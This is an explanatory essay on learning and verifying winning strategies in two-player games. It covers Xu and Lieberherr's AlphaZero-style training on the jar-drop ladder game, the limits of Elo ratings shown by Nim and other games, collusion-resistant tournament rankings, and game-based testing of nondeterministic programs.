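Xu and Lieberherr's account of the role swap is hard to follow. They call a rejection a "role-flip" and say that the refuter now claims that the larger number is possible. But they add that the proposer "has to accept" this number and look for the moves that would establish it, which is the tester's job. If "proposer" means the person who made the original proposal, then after proposing 7 she would have to test a ladder with eight levels and would lose, although 7 is the right answer. She would do better to propose 6 or even 1. The account makes sense only if "proposer" means whoever is now defending the claim about the ladder, so the name moves to the other player when the roles swap. Their remark that the refutation phase works the same way "regardless of the role-flip" supports this reading.

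*Formal Two-Party Debates*, a page of course notes from Northeastern University, where Xu and Lieberherr worked, does the same. In its example, a debater who denies that a solution is the best possible has to produce a better one. When both debaters agree about a claim, one has to argue against her own opinion, and the other scores no point for beating her. The refuter in the ladder game is in a similar position whenever the proposer names the right number, because she has to attack a true claim and can lose without making a mistake.

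## What happened when a learning program was trained to play both sides?

The table of N(k,q) already gives every correct move in the ladder game, so nobody needs a learning program to play it. Xu and Lieberherr wanted to know whether a program given only the rules could find those moves by playing the tester and the environment against each other.

They adapted AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero started from random play and within 24 hours could beat a champion program in each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

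### How the program learns

For decades, most chess programs relied on minimax. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes this method as looking ahead as far as possible and trying every move, since a harmless-looking move may set up an attack many moves later. If the program can look ahead to the end of the game, minimax gives the same answers as the marking procedure in Zermelo's proof. In 2006, Go programs began using a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some lines of play and deliberately skips others. At first, these programs judged a new position by finishing the game with random moves. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, a large formula whose numerical settings, or weights, change during training.

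The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move. The value is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each real move, the program runs a set number of simulations, and each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it has not visited before.
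2. It adds the possible moves from that position to its tree.
3. The network forecasts the result from there.
4. The program includes this forecast in the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

The score in the first step decides where the search spends its time. In position s, the search follows the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).

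Here N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried a in this position, and Σ N(s,b) is the total over all possible moves b. Q(s,a) is the average forecast after move a, from the point of view of the player who is choosing. P(s,a) is the probability the network's policy gives to a. The constant c, which was 1 in the ladder experiments, sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

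Suppose the environment is about to answer a drop, and the policy gives "break" a probability of 0.8 and "not break" 0.2. The search has tried "break" 15 times, with an average forecast of 0.1, and "not break" once, with a forecast of 0. The square root of 16 is 4, so "break" scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.3 and "not break" scores 0 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.4. The next simulation therefore tries "not break", although "break" has both the higher probability and the higher average forecast. If the forecast is 0 again, the score of "not break" falls to about 0.27 and the search returns to "break".

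In DeepMind's formula, the square root covers only the top of the fraction. Xu and Lieberherr say that in theory it should cover the whole fraction, and that DeepMind gave no reason for the change. They tried both versions, and the program quickly settled on a wrong strategy when it used the theoretical one.

After the last simulation, the program picks its real move at random, in proportion to the visit counts. A move with 96 of 128 visits has a three in four chance. The same program chooses the moves for both players until the game ends. It then uses the finished games as training material, changing the weights to reduce the error

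(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the actual result, v is the network's forecast, π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the policy gave it. The first part shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second as the policy comes closer to the visit shares. The network thus learns to guess immediately what the search needed many simulations to work out, and the next round of searches begins with better guesses.

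Xu and Lieberherr adapted the program for the ladder game. They trained one network for the proposal phase and another for the refutation phase, because naming the height of a ladder is quite different from testing it. Each network has a separate policy output for each player, because the tester and the environment choose from different moves.

Xu and Lieberherr also played each new network against the old one, which AlphaZero does not do. AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in Go, had replaced its network only when a new version won 55% of its games. That threshold would work poorly for the ladder, since two perfect players who swap roles tie. Xu and Lieberherr set theirs at 20%, so a new network could replace the old one after winning only nine matches out of forty. In practice, the matches served mainly to measure progress.

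### Ladders that are just short enough, and one that is too tall

Xu and Lieberherr published their first results in 2019 and a fuller account in 2020. They used a single computer with one graphics card, whereas DeepMind had used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. In each iteration, their program played 100 games against itself, trained on them, and then ran the forty matches between the new and old networks. They considered the training converged once the players' shares of correct moves stopped changing.

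With seven jars and seven tests, the tallest possible ladder has 128 levels. In the full game, the proposer first had to name that number, and the program took about 80 iterations of 25 minutes each, or some 33 hours, to converge. Xu and Lieberherr then left out the proposal phase and gave the players a ladder with 128 levels. The program now converged in 37 iterations of ten minutes each, or about six hours. The tester had learned binary search. It dropped the first jar from level 64 and halved the remaining ladder with every later drop. No other plan works, since seven tests can separate 128 levels only if each test halves the remaining levels exactly.

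Adding one more level to the ladder, for a total of 129, gave the environment the winning position. The tester then had no winning strategy to find, however long she trained. After convergence, the environment made only correct moves and the tester made none, the reverse of the result with 128 levels. The 2020 article prints the rule for the environment's correct answers the wrong way round, and these scores suggest that this is only a misprint. An environment that followed the printed rule would usually have kept the shorter part of the ladder, and the tester would have won.

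Training on the 129-level ladder took a long time. Xu and Lieberherr explain this by saying that a claim about "every" test is harder to establish than a claim that some test exists. I don't find this fully convincing, because with as many jars as tests, the environment can win simply by always keeping the longer part. The difficulty may lie in cases where the two parts are nearly equal. If the tester drops a jar from level 64, "not break" leaves 65 levels and wins for the environment, while "break" leaves 64 and loses. The network has to distinguish these two numbers reliably, and a tester learning to aim for the middle will keep producing such cases.

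The last two ladders had three jars and seven tests, so the tester could no longer simply halve the ladder with each test. One had 64 levels, the most possible with those jars and tests, and the other had 63. An iteration took eight minutes on both, but training converged in fewer iterations on the shorter ladder. That makes sense, because the shorter ladder has two correct first tests and the taller one has only one. Both results matched the ground truth.

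### Why the environment learned faster

In the early iterations, the environment won most games, even on ladders where the tester had a winning strategy. To examine this, Xu and Lieberherr counted faults. A player commits a fault when she gives away a winning position and her opponent then makes the move that exploits it.

A player's mistake counts as a fault only if the other player exploits it. Suppose there are two jars, three tests and seven levels. The only correct first test is level 3, but the tester drops a jar from level 2. If the environment answers "not break", five levels remain, and two jars and two tests can distinguish only four, so the tester has committed a fault. If it answers "break", only two levels remain and the tester can win by testing level 1 next, so the fault is the environment's.

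On the 128-level ladder the environment committed fewer faults than the tester, and Xu and Lieberherr take this as evidence that it learned faster. Its early lead in the matches is better evidence, because comparing faults is a little unfair to the tester. She starts every game on that ladder in a winning position, so she can commit a fault with her first drop, while the environment can't commit one until she has made a mistake.

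Their first reason for this lead is the number of choices. The environment chooses between only two answers, but the tester has 127 possible first drops. If both players moved at random on the 128-level ladder, the tester would win about 86% of the games, because random answers often throw away the longer part. If the environment instead always kept the longer part, a random tester would win only by halving the ladder exactly seven times in a row, which has a chance of about one in 78 million. The environment can therefore go from losing most games to winning practically all of them by adopting one simple rule, and the tester has no comparable shortcut.

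The other reason is that the environment moves last. Xu and Lieberherr give the argument in their 2019 version. The tester is sure to win on her final drop only if both possible answers win for her, which requires that exactly two levels remain before the drop. If three remain, she wins after one answer and loses after the other. If more remain, she loses after at least one answer. An environment that has learned only how to answer the final drop will therefore win most games against a weak tester, because she must get every earlier drop right to be left with only two levels.

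Such an uneven contest could stop learning. Xu and Lieberherr (2021), in *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS*, compare it to a match between an expert and a beginner. The beginner loses whatever she does, so she can't tell her better moves from her worse ones, and the expert has no reason to improve. They say the search partly protects against this, because when every move looks equally hopeless it spreads its visits evenly, so the weaker player's moves become more random and she keeps trying new ones. On the ladder, it probably also helped that the program picks its practice moves partly at random. Even an environment with a good policy would sometimes give a wrong answer, and the tester could learn from the games she won that way.

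### Hours of training for a problem that takes seconds

Xu and Lieberherr remark that minimax might solve the seven-jar game, which has only 4,257 positions, in a few seconds. They attribute their program's slowness to the number of moves available at each turn, because the search has to try every level at least once before it can learn which one is right.

This explanation does not fit very well with the paper's own account of the selection formula, in which the "+ 1" in the denominator lets the search pass over moves that the policy rates as unlikely. It works better for the start of training, when the policy has no useful preferences yet. With 128 simulations for 127 possible first drops, the search can try each drop about once and learns very little about any of them. But Go has 361 possible opening moves, and AlphaZero coped with those. The 2019 version puts more weight on limited computing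 power, which seems to me the more likely reason.

They also measured how many of the game's positions the search visited. On the 128-level ladder, it visited at most about 1,500 positions per practice game, or 35% of the total. The number fell once training had converged, apart from occasional rebounds. Xu and Lieberherr suggest that the program was learning to ignore irrelevant positions, and that this might explain how such programs can handle very large games.

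I would not read much into the 35%. It is an average for single games, and the program played 100 games in every iteration, so it may have visited a far larger share over the whole training. A single game can include seven drops and seven answers, with 128 simulations before each. That makes 1,792 simulations, which is a lot for a game of this size. I would also expect the later fall if the players had settled on a few lines of play and kept repeating them.

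A footnote in the 2020 article raises a more serious doubt. The experiments used version 1.15 of TensorFlow, a software library for training neural networks. When Xu and Lieberherr repeated them with version 2.0, the program no longer converged to the winning strategy. They thought the most likely cause was a bug in TensorFlow 2.0, but they had not found one. The failure could also mean that the training was sensitive to small changes in its setup. They noticed it because they could compare the program's moves with the correct ones, and it would have been much harder to spot on a problem without a known solution.

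### Other problems and faster training

*Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS* applies the program to a harder kind of problem, quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula is a sentence like "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…", in which each variable is either true or false. Hintikka's rules turn it into a game in which the proposer sets the "there is" variables and the refuter sets the "for every" variables. Xu and Lieberherr generated twenty random formulas with 21 variables each, ten true and ten false, and trained the program on each formula separately.

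In all twenty cases, the player who ought to win came to dominate, so the program judged every formula correctly. Xu and Lieberherr then replaced the losing player with a procedure that tried every possible series of replies, about 1,000 to 2,000 games per formula. Against this opponent, the proposer won an average of 87% of the games on the true formulas and the refuter won 85% on the false ones, while a winning strategy would have won every game. In many of the games they lost, the trained players had probably never faced the replies that beat them, because the opposing network didn't play them.

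This program used a separate network for each player. Xu and Lieberherr found that when both players shared one network, its internal descriptions of two successive positions were sometimes almost the same, even though a different player was to move in each, and the network confused the two players' tasks.

Xu and colleagues also adapted AlphaZero in 2021 to better learn games that come from logical sentences in general. Most of the group's later work is about speed. In *Dual Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kadam, Xu and Lieberherr (2021) took the output of a four-layer network after both the second layer and the last. The program uses the first two layers as a small, fast network to run many rough simulations, then prioritizes the positions visited most in a more accurate search with the full network. It also saves time by updating only the most recent moves on each path instead of all the moves.

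On a ladder with four jars, four tests and 16 levels, AlphaZero took about 12% longer to train than this method, and an earlier method with two separate networks took about 29% longer. In Connect Four, a much larger game, they took 32% and 34% longer. Kadam and colleagues counted a program as trained once it reached a certain score in a ranking of the competing programs, and they note that this does not mean it had found the best strategy. These savings are small compared with the difference between training, which takes hours, and minimax, which takes a few seconds.

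The same three researchers presented another version, Step-MCTS, at a conference in 2023. The summary in Northeastern University's *Accelerating Neural MCTS Algorithms Using Neural Sub-Net Structures* gives the same motive as before, that these programs converge slowly and use a lot of computing power and electricity. Step-MCTS divides the network into sub-networks, each of which builds its own look-ahead search tree to guide exploration.

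## If neither player makes mistakes any more, is their play perfect?

After training on the ladder converged, one player made only correct moves. Xu and Lieberherr conclude that this player was perfect. They argue that the other player would quickly find any remaining weakness, and the first player's score would then fall below 100%.

Xu and Lieberherr don't make the same claim for the player who scores 0%, whom they call the "doomed loser". She never has a winning position to preserve, so she scores 0% however well she plays, and she learns nothing from losing every game. They found her robust but suboptimal.

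This concession weakens their argument about the winner. The argument relies on an opponent who keeps looking for weaknesses, but the only opponent is the player bound to lose, who no longer gets useful feedback.

### A tester with a hidden mistake

Suppose that, on the ladder with two jars, three tests and seven levels, the tester has learned to start at level 3 and go on to levels 5 and 6 as long as the jar survives. If the jar breaks at level 3, she drops her last jar from level 2, when she should have tried level 1 first. The environment, meanwhile, has learned to always answer "not break".

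The tester will make only correct moves, however many games these two play. A complete winning plan contains six decisions, one for each level above the ground, but she only ever has to make three of them in this environment.

To beat her, the environment has to answer "break" twice in a row. If it answers "break" only to the first drop, her second jar survives at level 2, the only level left, and she wins as usual. Changing one answer therefore gives the environment no evidence that changing both would win. If it randomly changed one in ten of its usual answers, it would win about one game in a hundred. If it changed one in a hundred, it would win one game in ten thousand.

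In a game this small, an AlphaZero-style search would soon find the mistake by looking ahead. That is less certain on the ladder with 128 levels, seven jars and seven tests, where a winning plan contains 127 decisions. In 32 of these, the tester has four levels and two drops left, and only a drop from the middle is correct. Suppose she goes wrong in one of the 32. An environment that answered by tossing a coin would reach that position in one game out of 32, so the twenty matches a new network plays as tester would miss it about half the time. An environment that played the same way every game might never reach it.

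Something like this happened with the quantified Boolean formulas, where the dominant players still lost about one game in seven to a procedure that tried every series of replies.

The same check would work on the ladder. If the tester's moves are fixed, only the environment's answers can vary, and seven drops allow at most 128 series of answers. Playing them all would show whether the tester's plan is sound. With forty drops there could be about a trillion series, so a researcher would have to settle for training a new refuter against the frozen tester, as others later did with a Go program.

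### When to stop training

In their 2021 experiments, Xu and colleagues considered training finished when neither the new network nor the old one had made a mistake for five iterations in a row, which is 200 games at forty per iteration. If the environment chose its answers by coin toss, 200 games would expose the single mistake on the 128-level ladder about 96% of the time. If the environment always gave the same answers, even 2,000 games might not expose it.

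Waiting for several clean iterations is sensible, because faults can return after the first. When Xu and colleagues used a single network for both the policy and the value, faults reappeared in all 15 runs after training had seemed to converge. The faults stopped reappearing when they used two separate networks. With 25 simulations per move, their copy of the original AlphaZero method never reached zero faults within 100 iterations. It needed about 100 simulations per move to find the winning strategy.

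Counting faults requires knowing which positions are winning, and for most problems nobody has a table like N(k,q), so a researcher sees only who won. If the environment wins nearly every game, that is the correct final result on a ladder with 129 levels, but on a ladder with 128 levels it is what happens early in training. Without the table, it is hard to know whether the ladder is too tall or the tester needs more training.

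Xu and Lieberherr point out that a solution to the ladder problem is either entirely right or wrong, so stopping the program before it converges doesn't give a usable result, even as an approximation.

### Ratings in place of right answers

Xu and colleagues therefore tried two scores that need only the results of games. One was the Elo rating, familiar from chess. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the formula predicts that A will win a share of their games equal to

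1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

Players gain points when they do better than predicted and lose points when they do worse. The other score, α-Rank, uses a table of results between saved versions of the players and ranks versions higher if the others can't displace them.

Xu and colleagues tried both Elo ratings and α-Rank scores on a ladder with four jars, four tests and 16 levels, the most possible with that many jars and tests. The tester's Elo rating started at 600, fell until the fourth iteration and then rose steadily until the seventh. It jumped by about 550 points at the eighth and another 220 at the ninth, then stayed near 1,420. The α-Rank score was 0.02 for the first seven iterations, 0.97 at the eighth and 0.99 after that. Xu and colleagues take the jump as a sign that the program had found an optimal strategy. On a smaller ladder, with three jars, three tests and eight levels,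 the scores followed a similar pattern, and a count confirmed that both players' faults had fallen to zero.

That confirmation used the ground truth that the ratings were supposed to replace. The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change its predictions. A 550-point lead means the stronger player should win about 96% of the games between them, but it doesn't show how far either player is from perfect.

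A sudden jump in scores doesn't show that play is perfect either, because the flawed tester on the seven-level ladder would produce one too. Against environments that always answer "not break", she would go from losing to winning every game as soon as she learned to test levels 3, 5 and 6. A perfect tester would get the same results against them, and so the same score. If the scores then level off, newer versions are no longer doing better than older ones, which can happen because they are all perfect or because they all have the same blind spot.

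### Nim

Researchers have directly compared ratings with perfect play in Nim. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Perfect play has been known since 1901. Each heap can be written as a sum of different powers of two, so that 7 becomes 4 + 2 + 1. The player to move is losing if every power occurs an even number of times across the heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, for example, there are four 1s, two 2s and two 4s, so the player to move is losing. If there is also a heap of 9, that player can win by taking all of it.

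Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and gave it more simulations per move on the larger boards. They rated each new version by playing it against all its predecessors and also compared the network's outputs with the right answers.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Winner forecast correctly | Elo rating during training |
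|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Rose quickly |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Rose more slowly |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Rose, then levelled off after about 420 iterations |

With seven heaps, the network's forecasts were about as accurate as random guesses, and the moves it ranked highest were hardly better than random ones. Its rating had still risen because the program had become better at beating its own earlier versions.

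Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent. An "expert" finds the best move in every position that can legally arise. They illustrate the difference with one heap of 2 and, say, 100 heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the heap of 2, because every move after that removes exactly one heap and she wins whatever she plays. A program could become a champion by learning that single move. An expert would also have to know what to do when some of the single heaps are gone and the heap of 2 is still there. It should take two counters from the heap of 2 if the number of single heaps is even, and one if it is odd.

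For the ladder, being a champion is enough. The tester's plan has to cover every answer the environment could give, but it can leave out what she should do after a mistake she never makes.

Zhou and Riis use the Elo rating as their measure of a champion, which seems too generous. By their own definition a champion must beat any opponent, and the rating covers only earlier versions of the same program. On the seven-heap board, the program could not even find a good opening. After more than four million simulations, taking 7 from the heap of 11 had about 1% of the visits and taking 11 from the heap of 13 had less than 1%, although both moves win. (The paper lists taking 7 from the heap of 9 as a third winning move, but this loses. The right number is 3.)

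The five-heap program had a more surprising blind spot. In the starting position, it gave the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9, a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 from the heap of 9, which loses. The only winning move is to take 7 from that heap. The search tried taking 7 roughly nine times in about four million simulations, even though the network's own value estimate predicted that taking 8 would almost certainly lose.

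This position arises after only one move, when the first player takes 2 from the heap of 7. A program that nearly always takes the heap of 9 would hardly ever make that move in practice, which may be why the network had learned so little about the position.

Lack of practice is only part of the explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the neural networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board, the policy became about twice as accurate, reaching 80%. They also tried a version in which each player owns certain heaps, so that parity (whether a number is odd or even) no longer matters and the best play is to take one counter at a time. The neural network learned this within ten iterations. They conclude that the network struggles mainly with parity, because a single counter can change it.

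The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026. Riis comments in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* that "impressive performance alone is not proof" that a system has learned the underlying principle.

*NIM*, a web page with a playable version of the game, describes a partial remedy. A network that sees only the current position tends to stay near chance, but one that also sees the previous position can learn to restore the balance the opponent has just disturbed, so that every power of two again occurs an even number of times. This mainly helps a program that already plays well, because the program must have left a balanced position on its last turn. If that position was already unbalanced, the opponent's move alone doesn't show how to restore balance.

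### Attackers, defenders and a missed checkmate

The attacker-and-defender games show how much a player's skill can depend on her training partner. The board has levels 0 to K. In each turn, the attacker divides her pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other group move up one level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches level K.

The defender can find the perfect move by giving each piece at level l a weight of 1/2^(K−l). A piece one level below the top then weighs ½, and a piece two levels below weighs ¼. She has a winning strategy exactly when the total weight is less than 1. Each turn, she destroys the heavier group, which leaves a total of less than ½. Each surviving piece then moves up a level and doubles in weight, so the total is still less than 1. A piece at level K would weigh 1 by itself, so no piece can reach that level.

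In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, Maithra Raghu and colleagues trained defenders on boards with a starting weight of 0.95. The attacker played perfectly by making the two groups as equal in weight as possible, and the defenders learned to do well against it. The researchers then tested them against a weaker attacker, whose lighter group held only 10% to 40% of the weight. This should have made choosing which group to destroy easier, but the defenders did worse. In another test, with one piece in one group and none in the other, defenders sometimes destroyed the empty group.

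Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning coped better with the uneven groups. This gives Xu and Lieberherr's argument some support, since a learning opponent tries more things than a fixed one. But on a board with 15 levels and a starting weight of 1.1, the defender won when both sides learned together, even though the attacker has a winning strategy there. An attacker trained alone against a perfect defender won from the same position. Somebody who looked only at the results of training both sides together would have wrongly concluded that the position favoured the defender.

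The share of correct choices can mislead too. Raghu and colleagues compared a defender trained by playing with one trained directly on the right answers. The defender trained on the right answers destroyed the heavier group more often but won fewer games, because it made more fatal mistakes, which turn a winning position into a losing one. Not every wrong choice is fatal. If the groups weigh 0.4 and 0.3 and the defender destroys the lighter one, the remaining 0.4 doubles to 0.8 and the defender can still win.

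Chess has far too many positions for anyone to check them all in this way, but a position with a forced checkmate has a known right answer. Zhou and Riis examined one from a game between Stockfish, a chess program with a more traditional search, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the right first move a probability of 16.5%, but gave a rook check 35.9%. Leela had not found the checkmate after searching more than a million positions, although a traditional search would typically find one like it almost instantly.

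### A tournament that counts only proven mistakes

Before working on neural networks, Lieberherr faced a similar problem with tournaments. The Scientific Community Game, which he developed with his student Ahmed Abdelmeged and others, uses Hintikka's games to rank people, or programs they write, by how well they defend claims about computational problems. In *Computational Problem Solving Using Generalized Semantic Games*, Abdelmeged (2013) required that a perfect participant always rank at the top.

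Ordinary tournaments can't guarantee this. When two good participants agree about a claim, one of them has to argue against her own opinion, and in a knockout tournament she could be eliminated without making a mistake.

*Organizing Computational Problem Solving Communities via Collusion-Resistant Semantic Game Tournaments* (Abdelmeged, 2014) solves the problem by ignoring such losses. Each program first decides whether the claim is true by playing both sides against itself. Two programs then play one game if they chose different sides, or two games if they chose the same side, taking turns defending the side they didn't choose. *Side-Choosing Games for General Artificial Intelligence* (Lieberherr and Xu, 2016) compares this to playing devil's advocate. Only losses on the side a program chose count, and the program with the fewest such losses ranks highest.

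An unforced loss always means the participant made a mistake. She either chose the wrong side, or chose the right side and failed to play its winning strategy.

The rule also protects against a kind of cheating. Abdelmeged imagines two perfect participants, Player 1 and Player 2, and a third who wants Player 2 to finish alone at the top. The claim is true, and all three choose to be the proposer. Player 3 plays perfectly as the proposer against Player 1 but loses on purpose to Player 2. Each pair plays two games, with these results:

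| Participant | Wins | Losses | Wins against someone on her chosen side | Unforced losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking the players by any of the first three columns would put Player 2 ahead of Player 1, even though Player 1 has made no mistakes. In the last column, they are tied for first.

Abdelmeged also proves a more general result about rankings in which winning a game can never lower a participant's rank and losing one can never raise it. Such a ranking resists this kind of collusion exactly when the order of any two participants depends only on their own unforced losses. A participant then can't drop in rank because of games between other people or games she lost while playing devil's advocate.

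Participants on the more popular side play more games, but this gives them no advantage. With six proposers and two refuters, for example, each proposer plays twelve games and each refuter plays eight, but everyone has seven games that could produce an unforced loss, one against each opponent.

A perfect participant has no unforced losses, so she always ranks first, though she may tie with people who are not perfect. For example, the flawed tester on the seven-level ladder would tie with her if no opponent ever answered "break" twice. Colluders can't lower a perfect participant's rank, but they can protect a weak friend by not exploiting her mistakes. The friend then stays in first place unless someone outside the plot finds one of those mistakes.

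Abdelmeged recognises that the quality of the opponents matters. The proposed ranking page shows when each participant last changed her program, because a program that has gone longer without changes has been tested more. Participants may also try several moves at the same point in a game, which makes it easier to find mistakes. Abdelmeged leaves measuring how thoroughly participants test one another to future work.

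For the ladder problem, Abdelmeged's design avoids part of the difficulty. The proposer hands over her whole plan at once, and a program checks that it covers every level without using too many jars or tests, so it will catch a mistake like dropping the last jar from level 2. However, the refuter still chooses the number of jars and tests. If a program playing as proposer goes wrong only with five jars and nineteen tests, the error won't show up until somebody picks those numbers.

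## What changes when the system under test can answer differently each time?

On a real ladder, each level is either safe or unsafe, so the tester learns nothing new by dropping a second jar from the same level. A program, however, can respond to the same input differently on two occasions, and both responses may be correct. Blass and colleagues give two common reasons. The program may depend on something the tester can't see, such as the order in which the computer runs several tasks. Or the specification may leave a choice open, for example by requiring a set of results without fixing their order.

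### A specification as a board

In *Tester versus Bug*, van den Bos and Stoelinga use the specification as the game board. The specification consists of states, the inputs the tester can give in each state, and the outputs the program may produce there. Silence counts as an output, because a program that should respond and doesn't is faulty. In practice, the tester detects silence by waiting for a set time.

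A simple drinks machine might have this specification:

| State | Inputs | Permitted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Coin (leads to Paid) | Silence |
| Paid | None | Tea (leads to Served) or refund (leads back to Idle) |
| Served | None | Silence |

Suppose the tester wants to see the machine serve tea and is willing to try twice. Her strategy could be:

1. Insert a coin and wait. If the machine stays silent, it fails the test.
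2. If tea comes, wait again. The machine passes if it now stays silent and fails if it produces anything else.
3. If a refund comes, insert the coin again and wait. Treat silence or tea as before, but after a second refund, stop and record a pass.

The machine also fails if it produces tea or a refund before it has accepted a coin.

Van den Bos and Stoelinga prove that test cases correspond exactly to strategies of this kind that eventually stop and depend only on the inputs and outputs that actually took place. The second condition is needed because when the tester and the program try to act at once, only one action goes ahead, and a real tester may never learn what the program was about to do. Because of this correspondence, any algorithm that finds such strategies can also produce tests.

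A program conforms to its specification if, after any permitted sequence of inputs and outputs, it produces only outputs that the specification permits next. This relation is called ioco, short for input-output conformance. A program can conform while using fewer outputs than the specification permits, so a machine that refunds every coin and never serves tea conforms and would pass the test above.

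Ioco can also be stated in terms of games. One game is played on the real program and another on the specification, where the second player may choose any permitted output. The program conforms exactly when the second player could restrict the tester to every set of sequences that the program can restrict her to. A machine that always refunds conforms, because the second player could also refund every coin. A machine that keeps the coin and stays silent does not conform, because the specification doesn't permit the second player to do that.

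The proof covers only specifications in which the inputs and outputs so far determine the current state. Van den Bos and Stoelinga conjectured that the result held more generally, but Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans disproved this in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019). They showed that a weaker relation, uioco, matches a modified version of the game. They also argued that ioco is too strict for realistic tests in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

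### Testing while the program runs

Writing out a whole strategy in advance is easy for the drinks machine but quickly becomes impractical for larger programs. *On-The-Fly Testing of Reactive Systems* (Veanes, Campbell and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a chat server. Every member of the chat must receive the current message before anyone receives the next one, but the server may deliver each message to the members in any order. With three members, one message can arrive in six orders, and ten messages in about 60 million.

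Veanes and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, therefore had their tool choose each input during the test, so that it only has to deal with the outputs that actually occur. The tool runs a model of the program alongside the program itself and repeats two steps:

1. It waits for the program to do something. If the model prohibits the action, the program fails. Otherwise the tool updates the model and goes on waiting.
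2. If nothing happens within a set time, it picks an input that the model permits, gives it to both the program and the model, and compares the results.

The tool picks inputs at random, but the user can weight them. In a test of a program that stores items in a stack, for example, the weight for adding an item can shrink as the stack fills up. A weight can also fall by one each time the tool uses that input. When a test has run long enough, the tool switches to cleanup inputs, such as closing a file, until the program reaches a state where the test may end.

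Microsoft included this method in Spec Explorer, a testing tool that several of its product groups were using daily in 2005. They applied the method to web services and parts of operating systems. In a test of a chat server written in C#, it found several discrepancies between the program and its model. About half of the discrepancies that the tool's users found were mistakes in the model. A win for the tester therefore shows that the program and the model disagree, and somebody still has to find out which is wrong.

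### If the program is hostile

Random inputs may take a long time to reach the part of a program that the tester wants to examine. To choose inputs that reach it sooner, she has to assume something about how the program selects among its possible outputs.

The most cautious assumption, as in the ladder game, is that the system will always choose the least helpful answer. A winning strategy then takes the tester to her goal within a fixed number of moves, but she often has no such strategy. For example, she can't force the drinks machine to serve tea, because it can refund every coin.

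A hostile program can hide a bug throughout any finite test. For example, a faulty machine that can serve cold water instead of tea could serve only tea until the test ends. *Coverage and Games in Model-Based Testing* (van den Bos, 2020), a summary of the author's doctoral thesis, describes sets of tests that rule out all bugs unless the program has more than a chosen number of states. If the program can vary its answers, such a guarantee depends on the program eventually giving every answer it can.

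Testers often make an assumption of this kind, called fairness, that the program will make every possible choice if it gets enough opportunities. In *Pessimistic Testing*, Cohen (2009) objects that some permitted choices may be very unlikely, or impossible, in a particular program, so a tester who waits for them wastes her time. In Cohen's method, the tester continues only while she can force the program into a state she has not seen yet, whatever choices it makes. At each step, she picks the input that minimises the number of moves needed in the worst case.

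Applied strictly, this rule would be too pessimistic for the drinks machine. If we count inserting a coin and getting a response as a single operation, the machine could stay Idle forever by refunding every coin, so the tester shouldn't insert any. For operations that can fail and leave the state unchanged, Cohen lets the tester treat the failure as impossible until it has happened once. She would insert one coin and give up on tea if she got it back. Cohen tried the method on Microsoft's Hypervisor, which lets one computer run several operating systems. Even in tests with more than 100,000 states, choosing the moves took less time than the instrumentation needed to run the tests.

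### If the program answers at random

Suppose instead that the machine serves tea with probability ½ each time, independently of earlier attempts. The tester still can't be certain of getting tea within any given number of coins, but the chance that her first ten coins are all refunded is 1 in 1,024. If she keeps trying, she will get tea *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. An endless series of refunds is possible but has probability 0.

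The same holds for any fixed chance above zero, though a small chance may take many attempts. If the machine serves tea 1% of the time, the tester needs 100 attempts on average, and she has a 37% chance of still having no tea after 100. If the chance varies, it must not shrink too quickly. If it were 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, she would have some chance every time, but the probability of never getting tea would be one half.

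*Optimal Strategies for Testing Nondeterministic Systems* (Nachmanson, Veanes and colleagues, 2004) represented programs this way, with a cost for every move and a probability for each of the program's choices. Blass and colleagues developed the theory further. They mainly wanted to return a program to a clean state between tests. They proved that the tester has a strategy with finite average cost exactly when every state has some path to the goal.

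One of their examples shows how much it can matter whether the tester assumes the program answers randomly or is hostile. She can go straight to the goal at a cost of 3, or take a gamble that costs 2 and succeeds with probability 2/3. If the gamble fails, she is back where she started. She needs one and a half gambles on average, so both routes have an average cost of 3. If the chance of success were slightly higher, gambling would be the better choice. But a hostile program could make every gamble fail, so she might gamble forever, while the direct route would still cost 3.

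Blass and colleagues admit that testers usually don't know the probabilities and have to estimate them by experiment. Small errors in these estimates change the average cost only slightly. But this assumes that the real machine has some chance of producing every output in the model. If it never serves tea, for example, the tester will keep inserting coins forever.

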